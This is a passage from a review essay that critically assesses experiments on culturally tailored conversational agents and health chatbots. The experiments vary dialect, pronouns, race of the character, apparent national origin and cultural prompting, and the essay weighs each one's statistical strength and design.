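| Satisfaction with the coach | Indian arguments, with either look | 0.036 | 12% |

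The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the share of variance the effect explains, excluding variance explained by the other effects in the analysis.

The paper's title says that argumentation is more important than appearance. The satisfaction results support this most directly, since satisfaction depended on the arguments regardless of the agent's appearance. For decisional balance, the best coach had both Indian looks and Indian arguments. Murali and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that argumentation matters more, but in an interaction the effect of each factor depends on the other, so this result can't show which is more important.

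Indian participants gained more self-efficacy, or confidence, from the two consistent coaches than from the two mixed ones, even though one of the consistent coaches was American throughout. A designer who changes only an American coach's face and accent makes her a mixed character, and may leave Indian users less confident than the unchanged coach would.

This effect is also suspiciously large. The consistent and mixed groups differ by about 1.9 standard deviations, so the average person in the consistent group would have gained more confidence than about 97% of the mixed group. It is hard to believe that a mismatch between face and script causes such a large difference in 20 minutes, and with ten people per version, a few unusual participants can change an average substantially. The experiment needs to be repeated before designers rely on this effect.

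The satisfaction result has a different weakness. All the participants were Indian, so the script about family may simply have been the better script. Americans might well have preferred it too, since the importance of family varies little between countries. Showing that the arguments worked because they matched the user's culture would require finding that Americans prefer the American ones. Murali and colleagues planned to test Americans next.

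### Pauses, gestures and small talk

An agent can also imitate how people in a particular culture converse. In *Culture-specific communication management for virtual agents*, Endrass, Rehm and André (2009) first analysed videos of eight German and eight Japanese students getting to know a stranger, played by an actor. In about five minutes, the Japanese pairs fell silent for more than a second 31 times on average, and the German pairs 7 times. The Japanese pairs also talked over each other more often, 47 times to 32, though the difference was clear only when the researchers included very short overlaps.

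They then gave these habits to animated characters in a virtual beer garden. The characters spoke gibberish so that viewers would judge the timing and not the topic. In each half-minute clip, the German version had a single one-second pause, while the Japanese version had two one-second pauses and one two-second pause. Twelve German viewers preferred the German timing for both pauses and overlaps.

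Endrass, André and colleagues (2013) then showed the clips to Japanese viewers in *Investigating culture-related aspects of behavior for virtual characters*, and added gestures and posture. Each audience saw characters who looked like people from its own country, and only one aspect of behaviour changed at a time.

| Behaviour | Germans preferring the German version | Japanese preferring the Japanese version |
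|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 11 of 15 | 6 of 17 |
| Overlapping speech | 13 of 15 | 5 of 17 |
| Pauses and overlaps together | 11 of 15 | 9 of 16 |
| Speed of gestures | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Size of gestures | 13 of 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Posture | 11 of 15 | 13 of 17 |

Only the German viewers' preferences on overlaps and gesture size and the Japanese viewers' preference on posture were statistically significant. For pauses and overlaps, Japanese viewers tended to prefer the German version.

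Endrass and colleagues attribute this to their own method. They had counted how often Japanese speakers paused or spoke over each other, but had not examined why. Even an accurate average is not enough to determine when an agent should pause. In Japanese conversation, listeners often speak over the other person to show that they are following, and silence can carry meaning. The agents spoke gibberish, so there was nothing to follow, and their overlaps and silences may have looked like interruptions and awkward pauses.

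Small talk gave clearer results. The researchers wrote pairs of short dialogues, each with four topics. The German version had two topics about the speakers, and the Japanese version replaced one of those with a remark about the surroundings. Sixteen German viewers judged the German version more appropriate in 33 of 48 comparisons and the Japanese version in 5. Fourteen Japanese viewers chose the Japanese version in 22 of 42 comparisons and the German version in 11. In the remaining comparisons, viewers chose neither. Each viewer judged three pairs, but the statistical test treated all the judgments as independent, so it overstates how certain the result is. Even so, each group more often chose the version written for its own country.

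The software behind these characters allows German characters to behave differently from one another. Each character has a level of motivation $m$ to talk about a topic, and its culture sets a threshold $\theta$ for that kind of topic. The character raises the topic if $m > \theta$. A Japanese character with a strong interest in the other person's family can therefore still ask about it, but fewer Japanese characters than German ones will do so. Rehm (2010), in *Developing Enculturated Agents*, recommends layering personality over cultural habits in this way, so that agents don't just copy national stereotypes. This adds some variation among agents from the same culture, but it doesn't account for variation among users, some of whom may not like the typical manners of their country.

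The characters in these clips only talked to each other and did not try to persuade anyone. *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents* (Lucas, Boberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether small talk affects persuasion in different countries. Its agent, a small robot controlled by a hidden operator, was not tailored to a culture. In the United States and Japan, the robot argued for a particular ranking of ten items that a crew stranded on the moon would need. The researchers measured its influence by counting, before and after the conversation, how many of the 45 possible pairs of items the participant and the robot put in opposite orders. The robot used much the same arguments in translation, and it influenced Japanese participants less than Americans.

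Some participants then chatted with the robot about music and travel before it tried to persuade them again, this time about which artworks to save from a burning museum. When the robot made conversational errors in this second task, the earlier chat seemed to reduce its influence on Americans but, if anything, helped preserve its influence on Japanese participants. If so, a designer who expected errors would want to include the chat in Japan but not in the United States. But even with 198 participants, the statistical interaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

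### Matching faces and borrowed stereotypes

Other experiments have tested whether people listen more to a source from their own country. Zhou, Zhang and Bickmore (2017), in *Adapting a Persuasive Conversational Agent for the Chinese Culture*, extended work on tailored persuasive agents to Chinese culture. Murali and colleagues list it among several experiments in which users generally preferred an agent adapted to their own background. Outside agent research, Xu (2014), in *The Influence of the Message Source's National Identity*, studied 144 Chinese students in the United States and predicted that a recommendation would persuade them more if it came from a Chinese source than from an American one. The results did not match this prediction.

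Ozono, Schindler and colleagues compared four nationalities in *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?* (2025). In their second experiment, 15 Japanese, 11 Germans, 12 Egyptians and 28 Russians looked at pictures of 12 avatars and rated how willing they would be to take health advice from each. (These groups total 66 people, but the abstract gives 67.) The avatars were men and women with Asian, white or Arab features, in a white coat or a T-shirt.

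The six avatars in white coats took the top six places in all four countries. Only the Japanese gave the highest rating to an avatar of their own ethnicity, an Asian woman. Germans and Egyptians preferred the Asian man, who struck them as serious and sincere, and Russians preferred the Arab man, whose beard made him look older and more experienced. With 11 to 28 raters per country and 12 avatars to choose from, the exact winners could easily change in another sample, but the advantage of the white coat is much less likely to. In the elaboration likelihood model, the coat is a peripheral cue, and it worked in every country without adaptation. A face of the rater's own ethnicity was not necessary for a high rating and did not reliably help. Participants rated pictures, though, and the face may matter more when an avatar speaks.

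The first experiment, by Ozono and colleagues, tested arguments for eating vegetables before the rest of a meal. The 102 participants watched videos in which a human or an avatar either gave only the health benefits or added one of three claims: that most health-conscious young people already do it, that data support it, or that a professor recommends it. Before and after watching, participants rated how much they wanted to adopt the habit.

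The appeal to what others do had a significant negative effect on Japanese participants, although earlier research suggested it should work well on them. A designer relying on Japan's reputation for collectivism would probably have chosen it. Many of the Japanese participants distrusted the idea of doing something because everyone else does. Ozono and colleagues suggest that this is because most of them were university students, who like to think for themselves. Germans responded better to data and expert authority, and many Russians called the appeal to what others do suspicious.

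These national differences are hard to separate from other differences between the groups and the videos. About 89% of the Japanese participants had already heard of the diet, against 18% of the Germans, and some said the videos could not influence them because they already followed it. There were 58 Japanese participants and only 11 Germans. The speaker was a man in the Russian version and a woman in the other three. The prediction about Japan remains unsupported, but these problems mean the experiment can't show which appeal a designer should use there instead.

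Developers can also introduce stereotypes. Rehm warns that they follow their own culture's habits without noticing, for instance when they decide how wide a gesture should be. This may have happened in the beer garden experiment. The team designed the gestures in Germany and made them smaller for the Japanese version. Japanese viewers split evenly between the two versions, and Endrass and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking a German gesture may not produce a Japanese one.

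### What these experiments could detect

Yin and colleagues compared a matching coach with a mismatched one but included no neutral coach. This comparison exaggerates what a designer would gain by switching from a generic message to a tailored one. In the worked example in the previous section, harm done by the wrong group's message accounts for three quarters of the gap between it and the right group's message. Murali and colleagues have no neutral version either, unless one counts Angela, the sort of coach Indians in the United States would meet without any adaptation.

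The gap may have been smaller among these participants than it would be among other people. Everyone in the experiment with Katherine and Catalina spoke both languages and had lived among both cultures, and Murali and colleagues required at least six months in the United States. Such people are used to the other culture's style of advice. Newcomers might find a mismatched coach stranger, though they would be harder to recruit for a study in two languages.

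Sample size is a bigger problem. An experiment with 43 people has an 80% chance of detecting a reversal like the one between high and low scorers only if the matching coach helps one half by nearly 0.9 standard deviations and hurts the other by as much. Few persuasive messages have effects that large. To detect an effect half that size, the researchers would have needed about 170 people. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate from the same number of people would not have been significant. Null results from so few people are just as weak, including the finding that language made no difference.

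All of these experiments lasted a single session. Yin and colleagues ask whether the effects of cultural tailoring would fade over repeated conversations. There is reason to expect this, since a familiar accent or a remark about one's mother probably matters most when the user knows nothing else about the coach. But the effects could also grow, if a small irritation with a mismatched coach increases each time she appears.

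The experiments measured rankings, ratings and preferences, which can change without behavior changing. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Murali and colleagues followed their participants to see whether they exercised more, and Ozono and colleagues did not check what their participants ate first at dinner.

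## Experiments on dialect, forms of address and apparent origin

Unlike the designers of Catalina and Katherine, some researchers have kept the argument the same and changed only the agent's dialect, pronouns, picture or stated country of origin. Most asked users to rate the agent but did not measure whether it changed their minds.

Users may like an agent more because it resembles them. *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Cabral and Smith in which clients preferred human therapists of their own race, with the strongest preference among African Americans. Users may instead take an imitation of their dialect as mockery, because a dialect belongs to the people who grew up with it. Or they may expect standard language from anything that acts for an institution, even if they speak differently at home.

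If users respond to an agent's resemblance to them, they should rate it more warmly the more dialect it uses. If they hear dialect as mockery, it should offend them, especially when it is heavy. If they expect a standard register, dialect should make the agent seem unsuited to its job without offending them, and should do less harm when the agent acts as a companion than as a doctor.

### Imitating a dialect

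Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, studied African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They took 100 written conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy dialect, with instructions to change only the wording. In one light version, the chatbot tells a student struggling with maths, "Aight, let's go through your work together." A heavy version begins, "Look here baby".

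Twelve university students who speak the dialect in daily life rated the conversations. The chatbot that used Standard American English scored best for trustworthiness, warmth, apparent understanding and ease of conversation. Light dialect scored nearly as well, and heavier dialect scored worse. The resemblance account predicts the opposite, even for warmth.

Mockery does not explain the result well either, because the students preferred standard English even though they found light and medium dialect about as inoffensive. The preference was especially strong when they rated how comfortable they would feel talking to the chatbot and whether they would want a chatbot in that role to speak that way. Both results fit the explanation that students expected a standard register. But the scores are averaged across all five roles, so they can't show whether dialect lowered ratings less for a companion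 than for a doctor.

The students found heavy dialect more offensive, so mockery may account for part of its extra penalty. But the heavy versions also preserved the meaning less well and contained more grammatical errors by the rules of either variety, so some of the penalty may be for bad writing. The models were also told to write as a middle-aged woman, but raters remarked that most versions sounded like a young man.

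The raters often disagreed, and those who had liked the idea of a dialect-speaking chatbot beforehand gave notably different scores from those who had not. With only 12 students, the size of this difference is uncertain. Finch and colleagues suggest offering dialect as an option, which would let each user choose instead of tailoring the chatbot to a group.

### Ratings and reliance

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that measured what people did as well as what they thought. The participants were 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang. They watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. One agent offered help in standard English and the other in the participant's dialect or slang.

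For each question, participants could accept the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. The researchers withheld the suggested answer, so participants had to decide from the agent's wording alone. Reliance was the share of questions on which they accepted its response. The table gives differences in units of standard deviation.

| Outcome | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
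|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for standard English (0.12) | No clear difference (0.08 in favour of standard English, p = 0.09) |
| Trust | Higher for standard English (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower for standard English (0.21) | Lower for standard English (0.25) |
| Social presence (feeling connected to the agent) | No clear difference | Higher for queer slang (0.23) |
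| Preferred agent | Standard English (0.44) | No clear difference |

According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but the difference was not statistically significant for queer slang speakers. The two reliance figures are nearly equal, so they are little evidence that the groups behaved differently. The groups differed much more clearly in trust.

Dialect had a small effect on reliance compared with its effect on preference. Many African American English speakers preferred the standard agent but accepted help from the dialect agent almost as often. A designer who only asked people which agent they liked would overestimate how much dialect changes behaviour. Accepting a hidden answer to a trivia question is also quite different from changing one's mind about exercise or politics.

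These figures cover only the 399 African American English speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who recognised the agent's dialect or slang. They may exclude people who thought the imitation too poor to count, which would understate the penalty for imitating badly.

Basoah and colleagues suggest that the dialect agent did worse because it claimed an identity that software can't have. Some participants felt this way. One said that the dialect agent "sounds like a joke", and another objected to such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

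But the researchers also sorted participants' explanations by theme, and the counts support the expectation of a standard register more than perceived mockery. Only 1.4% of comments from African American English speakers called the dialect agent disrespectful, while 15.6% described the standard agent as easy to understand and 11.6% mentioned its formality. Queer slang speakers complained of disrespect almost four times as often (5.3%), yet they trusted the slang agent as much as the standard one. If perceived mockery were what lowered trust, queer slang speakers would be expected to show the larger drop. Participants may not mention feeling insulted in a one-line comment, so the counts don't rule out mockery.

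The resemblance account fits the results for queer slang best. About a third of the comments from participants in that part of the study expressed positive emotions, and one person wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" The slang made the agent feel more present but didn't increase trust or reliance. Basoah and colleagues point out that people often learn African American English at home as children but usually pick up queer slang later. The slang was also closer to a performance, since the researchers produced it by asking GPT-4 to imitate drag performers such as RuPaul.

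In both experiments, the user's side of the exchange was in standard English. The struggling student, for example, writes "I'm just not getting it" and gets a reply in dialect. An agent that replies in dialect to standard English has assumed from the person's race or sexuality how they speak. People might react better to an agent that used dialect only after they had used it themselves, but that would be tailoring to the individual rather than the group.

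### Formal and informal "you"

A designer working in French or German can hardly avoid choosing between informal address (*tu* or *du*) and formal address (*vous* or *Sie*). *The Terms of “You(s)”* (Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim, 2022) compared the two forms using Mia, a Swiss insurer's prototype health chatbot. The 284 participants (136 French speakers and 148 German speakers) clicked through Mia's introduction in their own language. Only the pronouns differed between versions.

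As the researchers expected, French speakers said they preferred *vous* and German speakers said they preferred *du*. On an 11-point scale from informal to formal, French speakers averaged 7.2 and German speakers 4.7. But using each group's preferred form didn't improve its ratings of Mia. The test for such an effect across 11 outcomes, including trust and intention to use the service, was far from significant (p = 0.89).

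Ratings depended instead on a combination of pronoun, language, age and gender (p = 0.005). Among German-speaking men, older participants rated Mia lower than younger ones did when it used *du*. This makes sense, because some older German speakers think it rude for a stranger to use *du* without permission. Older French-speaking women rated *vous* higher and *tu* lower than younger women did. Surprisingly, older French-speaking men rated *vous* lower than younger men did, while age made almost no difference to men's ratings of *tu*.

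Ollier and colleagues predicted that age and gender would matter but not in which direction, and they have no convincing explanation for the contrast between French-speaking men and women. The effect also looks too large to come from a pronoun in a few lines of introduction. Between the ages of 25 and 65, the advantage of *vous* over *tu* among French-speaking women would grow by about 5.4 points on a ten-point scale of willingness to recommend Mia.

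Each combination of pronoun, language and gender had only about 35 people. The same pattern appeared in nine of the 11 outcomes, but most of these are closely related (people who trust Mia also say they would cooperate with it), so they aren't nine separate confirmations. A designer needs to know how the two pronouns compare within one group, and only one of those comparisons, for French-speaking women's willingness to recommend Mia, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

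If the pattern is real, language alone is the wrong basis for choosing a pronoun, and even language and age together could mislead the designer. If it isn't, the experiment found no reason to prefer either form. Either way, asking each group which pronoun it wants would have given the designer a clear answer, but using that pronoun didn't improve the ratings.

### Matching a chatbot's race to the user's

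*Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations* (Liao, He and He, 2020) tested whether people respond better to a therapy chatbot that appears to share their race. The study randomly assigned 212 participants to a chatbot of the same race, a chatbot of a different race, or a control group. The paper reports that racial mirroring affected how close people felt to the chatbot, how satisfied they were and how comfortable they felt disclosing personal matters.

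Liao's dissertation describes an expanded version with 406 participants, probably including most of the earlier ones. The chatbot asked people about the biggest challenge in their lives and helped them plan a change. Its script stayed the same, and only its name and picture changed to present it as Molly (White), Ebony (Black), Camila (Hispanic), Jenny (Asian), one of four male characters or a robot called Robbie.

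Across all 406 participants, racial mirroring made no significant difference to any outcome. Liao then analysed each racial group separately and found effects among White participants. Results for Black, Asian and Latino participants were inconclusive.

| White participants' ratings | Same race | Robot | Different race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (1–6) | 3.47 | 3.33 | 3.22 |
| Expected future closeness (1–7) | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.21 |
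| Satisfaction | 3.48 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| Wish to continue (1–100) | 64.9 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| Comfort with disclosure (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.90 | 3.93 |

The first four rows fit the resemblance account, but the robot, Robbie, scored nearly as well as the same-race chatbot, and slightly higher on satisfaction. For satisfaction and expected closeness, the gap between the same-race and different-race chatbots comes mostly from the different-race chatbot scoring below Robbie. However, Robbie is an imperfect neutral baseline because it also lacked a human face.

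In the last row's study, by contrast, people felt closer to a chatbot of their own race but less comfortable confiding in it. Liao suggests that they worried more about being judged by a member of their own group. This discomfort could outweigh the gain in closeness for a persuasive agent that relies on honest answers about drinking or debt.

Liao had 165 White participants, but the published tests have 216 degrees of freedom, which would require more than 216 people. It is unclear whose answers the tests describe, so the small differences in the table need confirmation.

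When Liao asked participants which characters they would choose, members of every racial group favoured characters of their own race. The preference was strongest among Black participants, who chose Ebony about seven times as often as expected by chance. The experiment had too few Black participants (93 across three conditions) to establish whether being given a chatbot of their own race helped them. Letting users pick a character would satisfy these preferences without designers having to guess anyone's race.

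### Humanlike manner in different countries

Many chatbots have an informal, friendly manner in every country. If this manner worked well in some countries and badly in others, designers would need to vary it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether its effects differ by country in two experiments, using conversations with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food.

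The first experiment had 1,100 participants in ten countries, who all talked to the same chatbot in their own languages. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it as more humanlike (3.98 on a five-point scale) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Some of that gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales.

The second experiment avoided this problem by comparing versions of the chatbot within each country. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and sociability separately, giving four versions. One design had a name, a human emoji, informal wording and uneven response times, and the other had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. Sociability meant how much warmth and empathy the chatbot showed and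 whether it asked friendly follow-up questions.

Across the six countries, people sent more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but they didn't trust it more. The researchers measured trust with a game in which each person could send the chatbot up to 100 points, worth real money. The points tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to both versions. But they knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, which was a good reason to ignore its friendly manner.

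Results for individual countries were less uniform. In Brazil, a humanlike manner increased engagement and self-reported trust. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but no added sociability reduced self-reported trust and made people less willing to use the chatbot again. This doesn't fit the popular idea, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention, that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people there more open to humanlike machines. It could reflect the expectation of a standard register, if Japanese users found emojis and casual wording out of place in an otherwise matter-of-fact machine.

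The evidence for these national differences is weak. Each version had about 100 participants per country, enough to detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five would reach significance by chance. They call the country results exploratory but describe the effects as "culturally contingent" in the abstract. A designer could reasonably test a plainer chatbot in Japan but shouldn't assume it will do better.

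### A model's national origin

An agent can also belong to a group because of who made it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced the same GPT-4o chatbot to US adults either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. The 403 participants debated the chatbot for three rounds on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid, and it always argued against their initial view.

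Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The study had no control group that skipped the debate, so some of that movement may have another cause, such as people with strong opinions answering more moderately the second time. The lack of a control group doesn't affect the comparison between the two labels, which showed no significant difference in how far people moved.

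This null result is more informative than those from the small laboratory experiments. Liu and colleagues tested whether the difference between labels was small enough to ignore, and ruled out a gap of more than about five points, roughly half the average shift. A smaller effect is still possible. They also excluded people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country, so the result isn't explained by participants failing to notice the label.

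The evidence that national origin made no difference is weaker for surveillance, the political topic, where the researchers expected origin to matter most. The data favoured no difference over a difference by about 14 to 1 for social media, but by only 3.5 to 1 for surveillance. A debate about Taiwan, where China has an obvious stake, would be a harder test. Americans who thought their country deserved special treatment and more recognition changed their views less in general, but no less with the Chinese label than with the American one.

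The label did affect trust. Before the debate, participants thought the supposedly Chinese model was just as competent but less honest and less concerned for users, by 0.26 standard deviations. The resemblance account predicts this distrust, but it also predicts that people would resist the model's arguments, which they did not measurably do. Low trust in an agent that uses dialect or has a face of another race may likewise make little difference to how well it persuades.

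## Trials of health chatbots adapted to a community

According to Gkiouleka and colleagues, people who are financially and socially secure tend to gain more from behavioural health programmes, such as advice on diet, smoking or exercise, so a programme that works on average can still widen the health gap between rich and poor. People in disadvantaged groups are also less likely to attend, because sessions are held at inconvenient times, the staff don't speak their language or the content has little to do with how they live.

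Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Randomized Factorial Experiment to Optimize the Design of a Culturally Tailored … Chatbot Intervention* that Black women in the United States more often learn they have breast cancer at a late stage than White women do, and more often die of it. Many Black women distrust the health system, some because of how it has treated them. Phone calls from trained staff can help women get screened but cost a lot, and reminders on patient websites miss many Black patients, who use those sites less. A chatbot that works by text message could reach more of them, answer their questions and book the screening appointment.

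### What adapted programmes achieve when people deliver them

Most of the evidence for cultural adaptation comes from diabetes education. Studies usually measure HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months (a common target for people with diabetes is below 7%). Gkiouleka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies of diabetes care for African Americans, in which culturally adapted education lowered HbA1c by 0.8 percentage points. In another meta-analysis, which covered 12 studies and 1,495 participants, tailored education lowered HbA1c in ethnic minority groups more than standard care did, with the largest difference, 0.41 points, at six months.

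These gains are worthwhile, but they don't measure the effect of cultural adaptation alone, because most of the reviews compare a whole adapted programme with usual care, which often involves much less teaching and follow-up. An unadapted programme of the same length might have achieved some of the improvement.

The benefits look smaller when adapted treatment is compared with unadapted treatment. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques Adapted by AI*, Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) summarise the evidence on psychological therapy as showing slightly larger effects and fewer dropouts for adapted versions. Langevin and colleagues describe culturally tailored mammogram outreach to Black women as modestly effective.

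It is also unclear how much of the benefit a chatbot could reproduce. One review cited by Gkiouleka and colleagues found that diabetes programmes for Black patients worked best when they adapted the location, the people leading the sessions, the messages and the language together. A chatbot can adapt the messages and the language, but it can only imitate a local person and cannot meet patients in a church hall or community centre. Programmes led by community health workers or peers lowered HbA1c by 0.18 to 0.5 points, and some of that reduction may depend on patients knowing and trusting the people who lead them.

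### A chatbot for booking mammograms

Langevin and colleagues worked with Cierra Sisters, a breast cancer survivors' organisation that serves the Black community in Washington State, to script a chatbot that invites Black women to book a mammogram. Its character, a Black woman called Ebony, was presented as either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor. She spoke either directly, using commands and words like "now", or politely, using phrases like "would you like". A control version gave the same kind of information about breast cancer in Black women, but had no name or picture and never used the first person.

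The researchers randomly assigned 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 to one of the five versions. The women watched an animation of the chatbot's opening messages, then rated how much they trusted it and how likely they were to use it to book a mammogram.

| Version | Trust (1–5) | Intention to use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no character | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
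| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The overall tests found no significant difference between the five versions in trust (p = 0.29) or intention to use (p = 0.07). The polite doctor scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the control on both outcomes (p = 0.04 for each), but neither result would remain significant after correcting for the ten possible pairwise comparisons per outcome. The study's six hypotheses were also about each character or style averaged over its two versions, not about single versions such as the polite doctor.

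The data supported only one of those hypotheses, that women would trust the doctor more than the control (p = 0.04). The survivor's advantage in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The tests did not support two predictions about intention to use (p = 0.09 for the doctor and 0.91 for the survivor), although the paper's discussion reports both as upheld.

Langevin and colleagues found that women who saw a polite version of the chatbot were slightly more willing to use it than those who saw a direct version (3.70 against 3.49, p = 0.05), while trust was the same for both styles. They had expected the direct style to do better because older Black adults in an earlier interview study had preferred it. The reason for the difference is unclear, since the women did not rate the polite versions as significantly more polite or the direct ones as significantly more direct. The women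 may have noticed warmth instead, as 13% of those who saw a polite version called it warm, caring or friendly in their written comments, compared with 7% for the direct versions and 2% for the control.

These results don't show whether it helps for the chatbot to be Black, because every character in the experiment was a Black woman and the control had no character and no greeting. Several women found the control cold, and a friendly White or Asian doctor might also have done better. The control was itself partly tailored to Black women, because it presented facts about their risk, which Kreuter and colleagues would class as an evidential strategy.

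The largest difference in the table is between two versions of Ebony. Women were 0.48 points more willing to use the polite doctor than the direct survivor (p < 0.01). The two share a race and a name, so the difference, if real, must come from their job and manner. Ozono and colleagues asked people in four countries which avatar's health advice they would take, and whether the avatar wore a white coat also mattered more than its ethnicity.

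### Reactions to "Dr. Ebony"

Many women liked seeing a Black character. One was glad to see "someone with melanin features", and a woman in the control group suggested adding an African American avatar. Others found the character stereotyped. One objected that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hoop earrings. Another thought the doctor would have been just as effective as "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan".

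Sixteen women, about 4% of those who saw a character and left a comment, called the name Ebony stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive. Others may have disliked the name without mentioning it, because the researchers asked only what people liked or disliked about the presentation. Eleven of the 16 had seen the doctor. Langevin and colleagues suggest that the name did more damage to the doctor than to the survivor, but the gap between the two (6% and 3%) is small and could be due to chance.

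A participant in an earlier focus group had proposed the name Ebony, and the founder of Cierra Sisters had chosen the picture. Approval from the few community members whom the designers asked didn't prevent others from taking offence. Black participants chose the Black female character in Liao's therapy chatbot, also named Ebony, far more often than chance would predict. A designer who uses one character for everybody has to accept that some women will feel recognised and others singled out.

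The survivor character told women that a mammogram had saved her life, and several pointed out that software can't have had cancer. Changing the character's name would not fix this. One woman wrote, "She is just a chatbot", and proposed that a real survivor introduce herself and explain that she was using a chatbot to pass on her message. The chatbot would then still convey a survivor's experience, and the experience would be real.

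Women who rated their trust in the chatbot one point higher were 16 percentage points more likely to say they were "very likely" to use it, after adjusting for other answers such as their comfort with chatbots. This is weak evidence that designers should work on trust, because women gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone who likes a chatbot will probably rate it well on everything. The survivor versions also scored a little higher than the control on trust but no higher on intention to use the chatbot.

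No participants chatted with the chatbot or booked a mammogram through it. They came from online survey panels and were already fairly comfortable with chatbots, so they may not resemble the women screening programmes struggle to reach. They also took part between August and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and their expectations of a scripted chatbot may have changed a good deal since.

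### Adding one sentence to the prompt

Langevin and colleagues wrote a script because they worried that a language model would produce false or biased information. Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) instead let models write the replies in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, which tested cultural prompting for Chinese Americans who look after a family member. Community partners wrote messages in Chinese that such carers might send. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 answered 45 of them, with and without a sentence at the start of the prompt telling the model to consider the carers' Chinese background and to use language, values and communication styles that fit Chinese culture.

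Two replies to someone facing a hard decision about their mother show the effect. Without the sentence, GPT-4o told the person that it was normal to feel uncertain. With it, GPT-4o first acknowledged their distress, then wrote, "Your sense of duty and filial piety are clear."

Thirty-six Chinese Americans, who had lived in the United States for 21 years on average, rated the replies without knowing which version they were reading.

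| Rating | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with cultural prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 with cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence (1–7) | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| Cultural relevance (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.41 |
| Raters who liked it most | 5 | 19 | 4 | 8 |
| Raters who liked it least | 15 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

GPT-4o's gains were significant on all three scales, while DeepSeek-V3's were significant on none. DeepSeek-V3 had scored better on tests of factual knowledge about China, so a higher score on such tests evidently doesn't guarantee better replies to people from that culture. Xie and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that they developed the rest of the prompt on GPT models and didn't adjust it for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's adapted replies were also longer than DeepSeek's, which gave them more room for cultural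 detail.

The test favoured cultural prompting because the researchers selected only messages with rich cultural content from a pool of 144. They left out, for example, a complaint that hospital bills gave the writer a headache. Real users send many messages like that one. For these, the extra sentence in the prompt might do nothing, or it might lead the model to bring up filial piety when it isn't relevant.

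The adapted GPT-4o's ratings for cultural competence covered the whole scale from 1 to 7, even though the messages were chosen to suit it. The reply about filial piety would comfort a daughter who feels she is failing in her duty, but it might sound like pressure to one who resents having the duty. Cultural prompting doesn't include how an individual user feels about that duty, so the model can't take this into account unless she says so.

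Xie and colleagues also asked why the adapted replies seemed more empathic. Raters who saw a larger improvement in cultural relevance also saw a larger one in empathy, and once the analysis allowed for this, the prompt had no separate effect. They conclude that cultural responsiveness accounts for 40–50% of the gain in empathy, but those percentages describe how well differences between raters in one score predict differences in the other. By the same regression, cultural relevance would account for most of the average gain (0.67 × 0.54 = 0.36 of the 0.42 points).

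Neither figure proves that cultural fit causes empathy. The same people gave all the ratings, and a rater who preferred one reply would tend to rate it higher on every scale. A reply might score higher on both culture and empathy because it was more specific and sounded less official. Some raters did complain that GPT-4o without the cultural prompt "sounded like ChatGPT".

### Prompting against a psychologist, and against a person's own norms

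A longer prompt can specify what the model should adapt. Demetry and colleagues had AI translate two therapy exercises from Swedish into Arabic and adapt them using a framework with eight headings: language, persons, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. A Syrian-born psychologist in Sweden followed the same instructions and took four and a half hours. The 128 raters were Arabic-speaking immigrants, refugees and their descendants, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany.

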